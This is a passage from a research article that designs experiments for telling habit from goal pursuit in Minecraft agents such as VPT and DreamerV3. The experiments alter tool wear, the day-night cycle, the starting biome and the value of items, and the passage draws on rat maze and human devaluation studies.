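The 50-block descent can't test the never-breaking pickaxe, because an ordinary stone pickaxe already lasts 131 blocks and the agent needs no spares. The test for that pickaxe is a longer job, a tunnel two blocks high and 150 blocks long. Digging it means breaking 300 blocks, which takes one ordinary stone pickaxe and two spares. In the table below, the ten-use pickaxe is for the descent and the never-breaking one is for the tunnel.

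| Account | Ten uses, untold | Ten uses, told | Never breaks, untold | Never breaks, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of crafting when the hand is empty | No spares | No spares | No spares | No spares |
| Habit of packing a usual number of spares | Usual number | Usual number | Usual number | Usual number |
| Goal of finishing the job | None at first, more after breakages | Four spares, or the wood for them | Two spares at first | No spares |

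Telling the agent that its pickaxe will break after ten uses is the most informative test, because only goal pursuit predicts that the agent will make as many pickaxes as the tunnel requires. The pickaxe that never breaks is a useful test only if the agent already makes spares for the tunnel under the ordinary rules. If it does, and stops when told that its pickaxe can't break, it was probably making them for a purpose. If it never makes spares, goal pursuit and a habit of crafting a pickaxe when its hand is empty predict the same result.

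The experimenter can tell a planner how many blocks a pickaxe lasts without mentioning spares. As with the dirt recipe, VPT and DreamerV3 would need brief training on the changed step before the test. They would train underground, with fragile pickaxes and several spares already in the inventory. Failing to prepare for breakage in the test would again be weak evidence of habit, because stored long-run predictions could also explain it.

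### Which agents could notice the change

In the version where the agent is not told about the new rule, it can prepare only if it detects the change and remembers it until it is next on the surface.

| Agent | What it can see of the wear | What it can remember |
|---|---|---|
| VPT and STEVE-1 | A bar about 5 pixels wide | The last 6.4 seconds |
| DreamerV3 | Nothing until the pickaxe disappears | No fixed limit |
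| Dreamer 4 | A bar about 26 pixels wide | The last 9.6 seconds |
| Language-model planner | Depends on its interface | Whatever its notes or context retain |

The full durability bar is 26 pixels wide on VPT's 640-pixel-wide game screen, but only about five pixels wide and less than one pixel high in the shrunken image VPT receives. Each block mined takes about half a pixel off the bar of a ten-use pickaxe, compared with 0.04 pixels for an ordinary stone one. VPT might notice the faster wear, and its memory is just long enough to cover most of the pickaxe's life. But it will have forgotten the wear by the time it has climbed out and chopped a log, so we couldn't infer anything about its goals if it failed to prepare in the version where it isn't told about the change.

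A better test for VPT keeps the ordinary rules and starts it on the surface with a nearly worn-out stone pickaxe and the materials for another. The pickaxe's short red durability bar stays on the screen, so VPT doesn't have to remember how worn the tool is. If VPT goes underground without making a replacement, an outdated belief can't be the reason, but VPT might have failed to detect the bar. The experimenter can check this by showing VPT the same scene with a full bar and seeing whether its action probabilities change. If VPT does make a replacement, it may just have learned to craft when it sees a red bar.

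DreamerV3 can't see the bar that shows a tool's wear. Baker and colleagues note that MineRL, the research version of Minecraft on which DreamerV3's environment is based, removes the row of held items from the picture. DreamerV3's other inputs include the name of the item in its hand, but no measure of wear. It could learn that pickaxes had become fragile only by seeing them disappear. To learn that they had become unbreakable, it would have to mine more than a hundred blocks without one breaking. An unbreakable pickaxe would look different to VPT, because no bar would appear after the first block.

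A planner can also forget that tools now break sooner. In one set-up that Yi and colleagues tested, the language model condenses older parts of its record into a running summary when the text fills more than three quarters of what it can read at once. If the summary leaves out that pickaxes broke after ten blocks, the planner may go back underground without spares. The experimenter can read the summary and exclude runs where this detail is missing before counting a lack of spares as evidence of habit.

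## Inverting day and night

Inverting day and night changes when it is dangerous to look for items, whereas moving ores, swapping ingredients and weakening tools change how an agent gets them. In ordinary Minecraft, monsters come out after dark, and players learn to take shelter at dusk. If monsters came out by day instead, an agent that shelters out of habit should still take shelter at night, while one that is avoiding harm and knows the new rule should do so during the day.

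Nobody appears to have published this comparison on Minecraft agents as of December 2026. The closest experiment is *Mars*, which changed which creatures were dangerous in Crafter but not when they were dangerous.

### A 20-minute day

A Minecraft day lasts 20 minutes, and a new world starts at dawn. The Minecraft Wiki gives these times for clear weather:

| Minutes since dawn | What happens |
|---|---|
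| 10:00 | Sunset begins |
| 10:27 | Players can sleep in beds, and sunlight stops burning zombies and skeletons |
| 10:59 | Monsters start to appear outdoors |
| 19:00 | Monsters stop appearing outdoors |
| 19:33 | Sunlight burns zombies and skeletons again |
| 20:00 | The next day begins |

Monsters need darkness to appear, so caves can be dangerous at any hour. A player with a bed can sleep at dusk, which skips to dawn. Others wall themselves in, dig a hole and cover it, or put down torches, whose light stops monsters from appearing nearby. Some players stay out and fight.

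### Three different edits

"Inverting day and night" could mean starting the game at night, making monsters appear in daylight instead of in darkness, or changing only how the sky looks.

Starting the agent at night is the easiest edit, and MineDojo has a setting for it. But darkness still goes with danger, so the agent would shelter whether it had a habit of hiding from the dark or wanted to avoid harm. The other two edits separate the sky's brightness from danger. An experimenter can cover both by testing all four combinations of a bright or dark sky with safe or dangerous surroundings.

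MineDojo already has the tools to build these conditions. The experimenter stops the clock at noon or midnight, turns off the natural appearance of monsters, and summons zombies in the two dangerous conditions. Zombies burn in sunlight unless they are in shade, in water or wearing helmets, so all the summoned zombies should wear helmets. Spiders would be a poor choice because most don't attack in daylight.

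The agent should start with some dirt and no pickaxe, and its task should be to collect logs. With a pickaxe, it might dig down to look for stone or iron, and the experimenter could mistake this for taking shelter.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Bright, safe | Bright, dangerous | Dark, safe | Dark, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of sheltering under a dark sky | Works | Works | Shelters | Shelters |
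| Habit of fighting any monster in view | Works | Fights | Works | Fights |
| Avoids harm, believes the old rule | Works | Works until attacked, then shelters | Shelters | Shelters |
| Avoids harm, knows when monsters appear | Works | Shelters | Works | Shelters |

The two middle conditions are the informative ones because the sky doesn't match the danger. The experimenter should measure how often the agent shelters or fights in them, and count sheltering separately when no monster is in view, since the sight of a zombie could trigger either response. Fighting a zombie at noon shows that the agent is responding to more than the sky, but that response may still be a habit.

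The experiment needs all four conditions to measure how much the sky and the danger each affect sheltering. Suppose an agent shelters in 5% of games when it is bright and safe, 15% when it is bright and dangerous, 70% when it is dark and safe, and 80% when it is dark and dangerous. Darkness raises the average rate from 10% to 75%, while danger raises it only from 37.5% to 47.5%, so this agent responds mostly to the sky.

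If nobody has told the agent about the change, however, following the sky could reflect either a habit or an outdated belief. More exposure helps distinguish them only when it is bright and dangerous, because an agent that wants to avoid harm should start sheltering after a few zombie attacks. When it is dark and safe, an agent that seals itself in a hole sees no monsters, just as it would if the hole were protecting it, so it could hide every night without learning that it doesn't need to.

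The experimenter can tell a planner that monsters now appear only in daylight, then start the game at midnight and let the clock run. If the planner is avoiding harm, it should collect wood in the dark and finish a shelter before dawn, even though the instruction mentioned neither shelters nor dawn. Many guides advise players to hide at night, so a planner that repeats this advice would instead hide until dawn and go out in daylight. If a planner reads the time of day as text, the experimenter has to make sure the text matches the sky.

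DreamerV3 needs a different kind of warning, which could be brief training at noon in a closed pen with a zombie and nothing to build with. It could learn that daylight is dangerous, but it couldn't practise sheltering. In the test, it would stand in an open field at noon with dirt in its inventory. If it walled itself in before any zombie appeared, that would be good evidence that it was avoiding harm. If it didn't, that would be weak evidence of habit, since it might not connect the pen with the field. The same training would teach VPT little, because its reward did not depend on its health.

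### Which agents have met the night

An agent that has never learned to behave differently at night would keep working in the dark, and the experimenter might mistake this for a sensible response to a safe night. The condition that is both dark and dangerous therefore serves as a competence check. If the agent doesn't shelter there, its behavior in the other conditions gives little evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal or following a habit.

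VPT's reinforcement learning probably included no nights. Baker and colleagues started each ten-minute game in a new world. If those worlds started at dawn, as usual, every game ended as sunset began, 59 seconds before the first monsters could appear outdoors in clear weather. The agent could still have met monsters underground. Before reinforcement learning, the team had trained it on the first five minutes of videos about starting a new world, which would also mostly show daylight.

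The earlier version of VPT, which only imitated people, is a better subject. Baker and colleagues tested it in 60-minute games, long enough for three nights, and report that it "kills zombies that appear during the night". But the sight of a zombie could trigger the attack whatever the sky looked like. An experimenter would first have to find out whether this version ever shelters.

Each of DreamerV3's games could have included one night. According to Hafner and colleagues, the games lasted up to 30 minutes but ended if the agent died. A full game that started at dawn would include the whole first night and stop at the second sunset. The paper doesn't give the starting time, but the public code for another agent built on DreamerV3 (Hafner, Zholus and Samsami, 2023) starts Minecraft games at dawn, lets time pass and allows monsters to appear.

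If every game had run its full length, DreamerV3's 100 million training steps would have included about 2,800 nights. The number it actually saw depends on how often it survived for 11 minutes and how often it was underground by then. An experimenter could estimate both by running the trained agent and recording when it dies and whether it can see the sky. The available actions also limit what it could have learned to do at night. Those listed in the related code include placing dirt, but not sleeping in a bed or placing a torch.

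Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of paid players, many of whom played as they normally would, so the recordings probably include people dealing with the night. But the agent's fixed list of subgoals could keep it working after dark, so the experimenter would need to remove the list or add shelter to it.

Several published tests involve night or monsters without comparing the sky with the danger:

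- *GROOT* includes a test of using a shield against zombies, and lists understanding of the day-night cycle among the skills it assesses. But the test puts three zombies in front of the agent, which could raise its shield without taking any notice of the time.
- *Odyssey* resets its agent's world to peaceful difficulty, where monsters don't appear. Any night in those games would have been dark and safe, but there was no dangerous night for comparison.
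- *MC-EvoBench* sets the time of day for its tasks, but its main results compare agents and kinds of experience, not day and night.
- Yi and colleagues ran survival games that lasted three Minecraft days on easy difficulty, and agents that died could carry on. Their agents could have met three nights, all under the ordinary rules.

*Optimus-1* (2024), which presents another planner, described surviving in such a dangerous world as an open problem. Current planners may do better, but an agent that shelters badly could look like one that doesn't try to shelter, so the competence check matters for them too.

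### Separating night from a dark screen

Night also makes it harder to see, because the light from the sky outdoors falls from level 15 at noon to level 4. An agent that collects fewer logs at midnight may be failing to recognise trees, which is evidence of neither habit nor goal pursuit. It might also stand still or walk into a hole and appear to be hiding.

This problem is larger for some agents than for others because their brightness settings differ. Baker and colleagues raised the setting to 2 for VPT because many online videos use that value, while their paid players used the default of 0, labelled "gloomy" in the game. The code related to DreamerV3 sets it to 5, which may make the ground easy to see at night even though the sky is dark. VPT's training probably also included random changes in image brightness of up to 20% either way, but these would not have prepared it for a night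 scene.

A brightness control adds two safe scenes to the experiment. In the first, it is noon and the sun is in view, but a filter darkens the agent's image until the ground is as dim as at midnight. In the second, it is midnight and the moon and stars are visible, but the experimenter raises the brightness until the ground is as clear as at noon. The agent starts each scene facing a tree, so the experimenter can check whether it still recognises and chops trees.

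If the agent chops badly in both dim scenes and normally in both clear ones, poor vision explains the decline. If it shelters at the brightened midnight but not at the darkened noon, it is responding to the night sky. If it shelters at the darkened noon, it is responding to dimness itself and might also hide under thick trees or in a cave. The control identifies the cue but doesn't show why the agent responds to it. An agent that wants to avoid harm could also use the moon as a sign of danger, so the experimenter still needs the version in which the agent knows the new rule.

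### Staying safe for the sake of an item

Neither VPT nor DreamerV3 earned a reward just for surviving. VPT's reinforcement learning rewarded the agent only for items, including up to 16 torches. Torches were included partly because they keep enemies away, but the agent earned the reward for having them and rarely placed them. When it died, it dropped everything and reappeared near its starting point in the same game, so it lost items and time. Avoiding death was therefore useful mainly because it let the agent keep making progress.

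DreamerV3's penalty for losing all ten hearts was only a tenth of the reward for its first log. The penalty is even smaller in the related code, which measures health from 0 to 1 and subtracts only 0.01 for losing the whole bar. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether the health reward helped. Death was a bigger loss, because it ended the game and any chance of further milestones.

Even so, training gave DreamerV3 little reason to prepare for the night in advance. If it started a shelter at 10:27, when players can first go to bed, monsters would start to appear 646 steps later. A loss that far ahead counts for only 0.997⁶⁴⁶, or about 14%, of its full value. DreamerV3 had much more reason to respond to a zombie that was already close.

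An agent that avoids danger to protect an item should take more risks when it would keep the item after dying. The experimenter can test this with the setting that *JARVIS-1* used, which lets an agent keep its items when it dies. Suppose a planner has been asked for a diamond. It has an iron pickaxe, night has just fallen, and the entrance to its mine is across an open field. If it crosses now, it has a 50% chance of dying on the way and, if it gets there, a 60% chance of finding a diamond before time runs out. If it waits for morning, it will arrive safely but have only a 40% chance of finding one. If it dies and loses its pickaxe, it has no time to make another. If it dies but keeps the pickaxe, it can try again, with a 50% chance of finding a diamond.

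| Rule | Chance of a diamond if it crosses now | Chance if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Loses its items at death | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 40% |
| Keeps its items at death | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 50% = 55% | 40% |

A planner that is pursuing the diamond and knows these odds should wait under the ordinary rule and cross when it would keep its items after dying. One that shelters in both cases may have a habit of hiding from the dark, or it may value staying alive for its own sake. Telling it that the night is now safe can separate these explanations, because only a habit would keep it hiding.

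## Moving the starting biome

Moving the starting biome changes the agent's surroundings but not Minecraft's recipes, tools or dangers. In most games, an agent's first useful act is to chop a tree. Suppose it starts on a snowfield with no trees but a wooden hut in view. An agent with a habit of chopping trees should wander off, while an agent that wants wood and knows that walls can supply it should start taking wood from the hut. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this test on Minecraft agents.

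### Why a treeless start is not enough

Starting the agent in a desert would be simpler but would test little, because these agents have already played in, or learned from recordings of, many worlds. Baker and colleagues started each of VPT's practice games in a new world, and the online videos VPT imitated came from many players. DreamerV3 also got a new random world in every game, according to Hafner and colleagues. STEVE-1 and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings that OpenAI paid players to make, many of which begin in new worlds. STEVE-1 also learned from games played by versions of VPT.

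Minecraft doesn't place new players evenly across biomes, so treeless starts were probably a minority. But even if only 1% of VPT's 1.4 million practice games began out of sight of a tree, it would have had 14,000 games in which to learn to keep walking until it saw one.

Habit and goal pursuit both predict that an agent starting in a desert will walk until it reaches a tree. The agent might move forward out of habit until a tree triggers chopping, or it might be searching for wood. If it runs out of time before it reaches a tree, the desert may just have been too large.

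### Rats in a plus-maze

Psychologists in the 1940s had a similar disagreement over whether a rat in a maze learns a series of movements or where the food is. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the experiments they designed to find out.

The maze has four arms in the shape of a cross. In training, the experimenter always releases the rat from the north arm and puts food in the west arm, so the rat has to turn right. The rat would take the same path whether it was learning to turn right or to go to a particular place. The experimenter then releases it from the south arm. If the rat turns right again, it ends up in the east arm. If it goes to where the food used to be, it turns left.

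Most rats go to the place after a little training but repeat the turn after a lot of it. In mazes filled with water, however, rats often show no early preference, or begin by repeating the turn and later switch to the place. Some studies find the usual shift only in males. Rats also favour the turn when they are under stress or when the room around the maze is bare. Frank Restle, who reviewed the early experiments, concluded that rats have no innate tendency to learn places rather than turns, or the reverse, and use whatever cues are relevant.

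The maze design works well because the rat can reach both arms equally easily from the new start, so if it repeats the old turn, the reason isn't lack of ability. An agent moved to a desert, by contrast, might fail because it gets lost. A Minecraft version should therefore leave the agent able to take either of two actions, one expected from goal pursuit and the other from habit.

The effect of training is also worth testing. Some public versions of VPT were trained only to imitate people, and others were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Anyone who retrains DreamerV3 can save copies along the way. If early copies can already chop trees but take wood from the hut, and later copies walk past it, that would resemble the rats' shift from place to turn.

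The analogy has limits. A rat returns to the same room every day, but an agent gets a new world in each game, so it can't remember where the wood is. Also, going to the west arm shows only that the rat knows where the food was. Showing that it wants the food would take a test such as outcome devaluation.

### A hut on a snowfield

Minecraft already has wood in places without trees. Houses in snowy villages contain logs and planks, planks support the roofs of abandoned mineshafts, and shipwrecks sometimes lie on beaches. But mineshafts are dark, desert villages consist mostly of sandstone, and DreamerV3's version of the game has no shipwrecks. Village houses may also contain chests, and Hafner and colleagues found that a version of VPT that only imitated people got small amounts of stone and iron in unusual ways, such as from loot chests. Building an empty plank hut about ten blocks in front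 of the agent would be cleaner.

The agent should have no tree in view, because a tree would give it good reason to ignore the hut. It needs nine planks for a crafting table, sticks and a wooden pickaxe. Breaking a plank block by hand takes three seconds, the same as a log, but each log makes four planks. Taking the planks from the hut would therefore take 27 seconds, compared with nine seconds to chop three logs. VPT's rewards also favoured trees. A log was worth 1/8 + 4 × 1/20 = 0.325 points once the agent had turned it into planks, while a plank from a wall was worth 0.05.

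The test compares how often the agent takes a plank from the hut within a minute and how often it chops a tree standing in the same spot. A third start, with a stone hut, shows how often the agent hits any building in its way. All three starts should use the same set of worlds, as Lifshitz and colleagues did when they compared instructions for STEVE-1. They ran ten games per instruction, which would be too few here because seven successes in ten games are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

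Taking wood from buildings may not be new to these agents. Baker and colleagues saw VPT find villages and take items from chests, and it did so more often after extra training on house building. STEVE-1 learned partly from people building houses, who probably sometimes removed a misplaced plank. The paid players' recordings include notes of game events, which may let an experimenter count how often players took planks from a building before chopping a tree.

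An agent might also want wood but believe that only trees provide it. To correct that belief, the experimenter can start the agent inside the hut and leave out the door. The agent then has to break two blocks to get out, which gives it two planks. Once outside, it needs seven more, which it can take from the hut.

| Account | Tree in view | Hut in view | After breaking out of the hut |
|---|---|---|---|
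| Habit of chopping trees | Chops | Walks away | Walks away |
| Habit of hitting anything that looks like wood | Chops | Takes planks | Takes planks |
| Wants wood, believes only trees provide it | Chops | Looks for a tree | Takes planks |
| Wants wood, knows buildings contain it | Chops | Takes planks | Takes planks |

If an agent breaks out and then walks away, an outdated belief about where wood comes from doesn't explain this well. But the agent may not have noticed the planks it picked up, so the experimenter should check that it can use two planks placed in its inventory, for instance by making sticks.

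STEVE-1 needs an instruction that doesn't mention trees. Lifshitz and colleagues used "chop a tree", which gives an agent following it no reason to touch a hut. The hut also has to be close, because STEVE-1 learned to reach outcomes at most 200 steps, or ten seconds, ahead.

For a planner such as Voyager, the hut tests the skill library as well as the language model. A stored program for gathering wood would probably search for logs, and a hut made of planks has none. A planner acting from habit would run the program again or explore until it found a tree, while one pursuing a pickaxe should write a new program to take the planks it needs from the wall.

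### A tree that yields no wood

Taking planks from the hut doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing wood. An agent that hits anything brown and trunk-like might do it too, much as VPT attacked the villager under the leaves. STEVE-1 makes similar substitutions. When its instruction is a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. Lifshitz and colleagues point out that such substitutions can help when the requested task is impossible, as chopping a tree would be on the snowfield.

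An early plus-maze experiment had the same weakness. Its only landmark was a reflective disc, which the experimenters moved to the other side of the room to test the rats. Goodman notes that running towards a single visible cue can itself be a learned response. Later experimenters put several objects around the room and left them in place while they changed the rat's starting arm.

The experimenter can build a decoy tree that yields no wood. The trunk is brown terracotta, a kind of baked clay that drops nothing when a player breaks it by hand, and the top is green wool, since real leaves sometimes drop sticks. The agent starts midway between the decoy and the hut, which swap sides from game to game. An agent that responds to the shape and colour of a tree should go to the decoy, while one that is pursuing wood should go to the hut, provided it knows that the hut can supply wood and can tell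 clay from bark.

VPT might not be able to tell clay from bark in the small image it receives. A separate trial should therefore offer it a real tree and a false one. If it hits both equally often, choosing the false tree over the hut is not evidence of habit.

An agent that chooses the hut might still have a more specific reflex, triggered by the look of planks. To test for this, the experimenter adds a second decoy, a hut whose planks look identical to wood but drop nothing, and counts how many blocks the agent breaks before it leaves. Wood drops an item in the ordinary game, so the agent had little chance in training to learn a habit of giving up on wood that doesn't. An agent acting on reflex should keep breaking the wall, whereas one pursuing planks should stop after a few blocks and look elsewhere. VPT can remember about two failures at a time, because each block takes three seconds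 to break. The task is easier for DreamerV3, since its count of planks would stay at zero.

### How much a new look matters

The agent may also ignore the hut because it doesn't recognise the wood. An experiment in Crafter gives some idea of how much unfamiliar appearances can matter. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CrafterOOD, a set of 15 altered versions of the game. In some, trees, cows, zombies, stone, coal and skeletons each came in four colour variants. The researchers trained agents for a million steps on different mixtures of the variants, then tested them on only the second, third and fourth.

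The table shows scores for two of the six designs tested. Each score averages success rates across Crafter's achievements. One design has a memory, and the other, called object-centric, divides the image into patches and learns which ones to attend to.

| Share of first variant in training | Share of each other variant | Agent with memory, training → test | Object-centric agent, training → test |
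|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 11.5 → 11.6 | 9.7 → 9.7 |
| 76% | 8% | 11.6 → 10.7 | 9.8 → 9.2 |
| 94% | 2% | 11.7 → 9.8 | 10.5 → 9.9 |
| 97% | 1% | 12.0 → 8.6 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 11.9 → 6.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

Agents that had never seen the new colours did much worse, although a recoloured tree still yielded wood. An agent that wants wood can't seek it from something it doesn't recognise, so this result is not evidence of habit. When each new variant made up just 1% of the training mixture, the agent with memory scored 8.6 instead of 6.8. Seeing a few wooden buildings in training could likewise affect whether an agent uses the hut.

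Other versions of CrafterOOD changed how many objects there were. The richest world had 764 trees and 3 zombies, the ordinary one 189 trees and 15 zombies, and the harshest 52 trees and 60 zombies. One standard agent scored 14.6 in the richest world, where it had trained, and 3.0 in the harshest. But Stanić and colleagues did not report scores for agents trained in the harshest world, so the drop may largely reflect how hard that world is. In the ordinary world, the object-centric agent trained in the richest world scored 12.8, while agents of the same design trained in the ordinary world scored about 11. A low score where wood is scarce is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't adapt. *Mars*, published two years later, changed Crafter's rules instead.

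Stanić and colleagues also found that an agent with no memory could unlock 19 of Crafter's 22 achievements. They suspected it was using the inventory display to keep track of its progress. When they removed the display from another memoryless agent, its score fell from 10.3 to 6.9. Such an agent could get through much of the technology tree by responding to what it is carrying, as in the habit account.

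After DreamerV3 takes planks from the hut, its item record would show planks but no logs, a combination it has probably seldom encountered. If it then left to look for a tree, the unfamiliar record might have disrupted its behavior, or it might be seeking the point for its first log. As with the wooden pickaxe, the experimenter can edit the record to show that the agent has already held a log, then check that it still chops trees in a game that has them.

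## Making the sought item free or worthless

An experimenter can change whether an item is worth getting, by giving the agent plenty of it at the start or by making it worthless. The tests described so far instead change how the agent gets the item or what happens on the way. An agent that chops trees out of habit should keep chopping when it has no use for more logs, while one that chops to get logs should stop. This test is the closest of the six to the lever-press experiments on rats, because chopping still produces a log and only its value changes.

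As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled version of this test on Minecraft agents, although Jucys and colleagues tried two informal ones on VPT. Animal research gives little idea of what to expect. Carvalho and colleagues list a complex task as one condition under which behaviour appears goal-directed and extensive training as one under which it appears habitual, and VPT's training involved both.

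### Why a frozen policy can't discover the change

Adams and Dickinson's rats learned that the food made them ill, which gave them a reason to press the lever less. A frozen policy can't learn that diamonds have lost their value, because it receives no reward signal while it plays. If the experimenter sets the reward for diamonds to zero, neither the agent's screen nor its weights change, so it will keep mining diamonds whether out of habit or because it wants them.

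The empty food tray is easier to copy, because a frozen policy can't gradually unlearn anything during the test.

An agent that keeps learning during the test may unlearn a habit and so appear to be pursuing a goal. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated learner that chose between pressing a lever and leisure. For between 100 and 2,000 trials, pressing earned 1 point half the time and leisure always earned 0.1. For the next 750 trials, pressing earned nothing and leisure earned either 0.1 or 1.1, with equal chances. The test measured how likely the agent was to press at the end of those 750 trials, by which time even a pure habit could have faded as the agent learned from the new rewards.

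Starting from a frozen policy, an experimenter can give the agent the item at the start, briefly retrain it with a penalty for the item, or change its instructions.

| Method | Habit account | Goal account | What could make a habit look like a goal | What could make a goal look like a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply logs at the start | Keeps chopping | Moves on to the next step | Logs in the inventory trigger crafting | The agent wants logs for their own sake |
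| Penalise iron ingots elsewhere | Smelts iron as usual | Smelts less | Retraining damaged the agent's ability to smelt | The agent connects the penalty only with the place of retraining |
| Change the instruction | Repeats the old steps | Drops steps that served only the old item | The new words trigger a different response | The agent has another use for the item |

### Free logs and a block of diamond ore

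In the trial described earlier, Jucys and colleagues gave VPT free logs to find out what prompts it to make a crafting table. The trigger might be chopping for a while, or seeing a tree's top log from below.

Excluding the first attempt, which prompted all the others, VPT dropped its logs and went to find trees in about one game in 500. In most games it used the logs, which is more informative because it shows that VPT didn't need to chop for a while or see the top log before it started crafting. But logs in the inventory could themselves trigger crafting, as the habit account holds. Jucys and colleagues also don't report whether VPT chopped fewer trees in these games than usual.

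In the other trial, VPT had an iron pickaxe and chose a tree over diamond ore in one run and the ore in the next. From these two runs, its true chance of choosing the ore could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Choosing the tree was also at most a small mistake, because the ore would still be there afterwards. A log takes 60 ticks to chop and the ore about 15 to mine. With VPT's rewards and its discount of 0.999 per tick, an agent that takes one log before the diamond loses less than 6% of the total discounted reward, ignoring walking time.

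Jucys and colleagues call these trials anecdotes and compare them to the stories in Eugene Linden's books about surprising animal behaviour. Their main reason is the randomness in VPT's actions. When they placed two villagers under leaves at equal distances in roughly 100 games, VPT went left about half the time and right about half the time, but in several games it ran past both villagers, and once it turned round and went away. Measuring a preference to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 games, or about 100 hours of processor time. The researchers also studied only one copy of VPT, which they liken to running an animal laboratory with a single rat.

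Combining the two trials would make a better test. The agent starts with an iron pickaxe, facing a tree and diamond ore, and has either no logs or a stack of 64, far more than the five VPT needs or the eight that earned it rewards. If VPT chops trees because it needs logs, it should go to the ore first more often when it has the stack. If the sight of a tree triggers chopping, the stack should make no difference.

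A shift towards the ore could still come from habit. VPT normally chops four logs and then starts crafting, so it may have learned to leave trees alone whenever its inventory holds several logs. The experimenter can check this by starting VPT in an ordinary game with a crafting table, which reduces the number of logs it needs by one without supplying any. If VPT then chops three logs instead of four, a habit of stopping at four doesn't explain the difference. VPT normally gets a table only after it has had logs, so it had little chance in training to learn a special habit for starting with a table and no logs.

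If an agent keeps collecting an item it already has plenty of, it may be pursuing the item as a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues found something like this in a maze game where the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

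Langosco and colleagues say this agent learned the objective of collecting keys. A habit of heading for any key in sight would explain its behaviour at least as well, and better explains its attempts to reach the display. VPT is less likely to have had a desire for logs in themselves, because it rarely collected the extra logs that would have earned it rewards.

### What went wrong in tests on people

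Psychologists have struggled to make tests of this kind work on people. Habits are supposed to grow with practice, so a good test should find more of them after longer training. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to show this. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised with each signal twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that it was safe, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer practice did not strengthen habits. Of the other four attempts, one used a loud noise, one used a task with crossed-out outcomes like the one described earlier, and two repeated the only study that had succeeded in people, which used snacks as rewards.

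In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) kept the reward's value the same but changed whether pressing a key was the better way to get it. In training, pressing brought coins 60% of the time and waiting brought none. In the test, pressing still brought coins 60% of the time, but waiting brought them 90% of the time. Over three days, participants practised with one signal four times as much as with another. In the first of three experiments, they pressed in roughly 90% of the one-second intervals during training and fewer than 40% during the test, whichever signal they saw. The other two experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

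Some participants kept pressing, but they tended to be those who thought pressing still brought coins. Molinero and colleagues therefore regard them as pursuing the coins under a mistaken belief, as in the outdated-belief goal account.

A test can also fail because the reward never lost its value. In two earlier studies with snacks, most people kept pressing for a food after eating their fill of it, even after only one day of training. The researchers concluded that habits had formed that quickly. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these people still wanted the food. They may have planned to eat it later or thought that collecting more counted as doing well. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

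Vázquez-Millán and colleagues ran a version in which participants earned money by collecting diamonds and gold bars. They then announced that one of the two would cost participants money. About 66% of the 107 participants clearly cut back on that item, and most of the rest cut back a little. Participants who had practised for three days were more likely to cut back clearly than those who had practised for one. Those who disliked the devalued item least also changed their behaviour least, and the two snack studies showed a similar pattern. But the correlations were modest (0.20 to 0.32), so failed devaluation may not account for everyone who carried on.

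These studies suggest checking each Minecraft agent separately. If an agent keeps collecting an item, the experimenter needs evidence that the item has lost its value for that agent and that the agent knows which act produces it before calling the behavior a habit. The studies also weaken the case for validating a test by whether it finds more habit in agents that trained for longer, because a test can miss habits that exist and longer training doesn't always produce them.

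Molinero and colleagues also point to evidence that people can easily hold back a practised response, and that habits show more clearly when people have to make a different response within about half a second. This is another reason to put ore beside the tree instead of only recording whether the agent stops chopping.

### Penalising the item elsewhere

Retraining comes closer to what the rats went through. The experimenter could put VPT in a bare stone room with loose iron ingots on the floor but no ore or furnace, and subtract points for each ingot it picks up. Once VPT reliably avoids the ingots, the experimenter freezes its weights and puts it in the ordinary game, beside a furnace, with iron ore and fuel. If VPT smelts iron to get ingots, it should now smelt less. A habit of loading the furnace should persist, since the retraining never involved a furnace.

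Retraining could also damage the agent, so the experiment should include a second copy of VPT that loses points for picking up torches. The experimenter gives both copies the materials to smelt iron and craft torches. If the copies are pursuing these outcomes, the one with the ingot penalty should smelt less and make torches as usual, while the one with the torch penalty should make fewer torches and smelt as usual. General damage would reduce both activities in both copies. This design follows the rat experiment, which compared aversions to two foods.

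Logs would be a poor choice of item because a loose log looks like a small piece of tree trunk, so an agent that had learned to avoid loose logs might also avoid trees because of how they look. An ingot looks nothing like a furnace, but finished ingots appear in the furnace menu, so the experimenter should count only the ore the agent puts in before any ingot is visible. The recipe book should also be hidden, because it shows a picture of a torch.

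The size of the penalty matters because VPT can use ingots to get other things. Three ingots make an iron pickaxe, which earned VPT 4 points in training, and it found a diamond, worth 8/3 points, in almost 20% of games. Ignoring discounting and any further diamonds, three ingots lead to about:

4 + 0.2 × 8/3 ≈ 4.5 points

A penalty of one point per ingot totals 3 points for the three ingots, so an agent pursuing the pickaxe should still smelt. A penalty of five points per ingot totals 15, which is more than the 4.5 points and the 4 points that the ingots themselves earned.

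The experimenter also has to check that the penalty carries over to an ordinary world by scattering loose ingots there. If VPT picks them up, it has learned only to avoid ingots in a stone room, and its smelting is no evidence of habit. If it avoids loose ingots everywhere but still loads the furnace, that is much better evidence of habit. Even then, VPT might have a goal of avoiding ingots but no record that furnaces produce them.

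If VPT smelts less, it has combined what it learned about ingots with what it had already learned about furnaces, which a pure habit could not do. This wouldn't show that it plans step by step, because stored long-run predictions are enough to explain the change when only an item's value has changed. As with the dirt recipe, DreamerV3's retraining would have to leave out recordings of the step being tested, in this case smelting.

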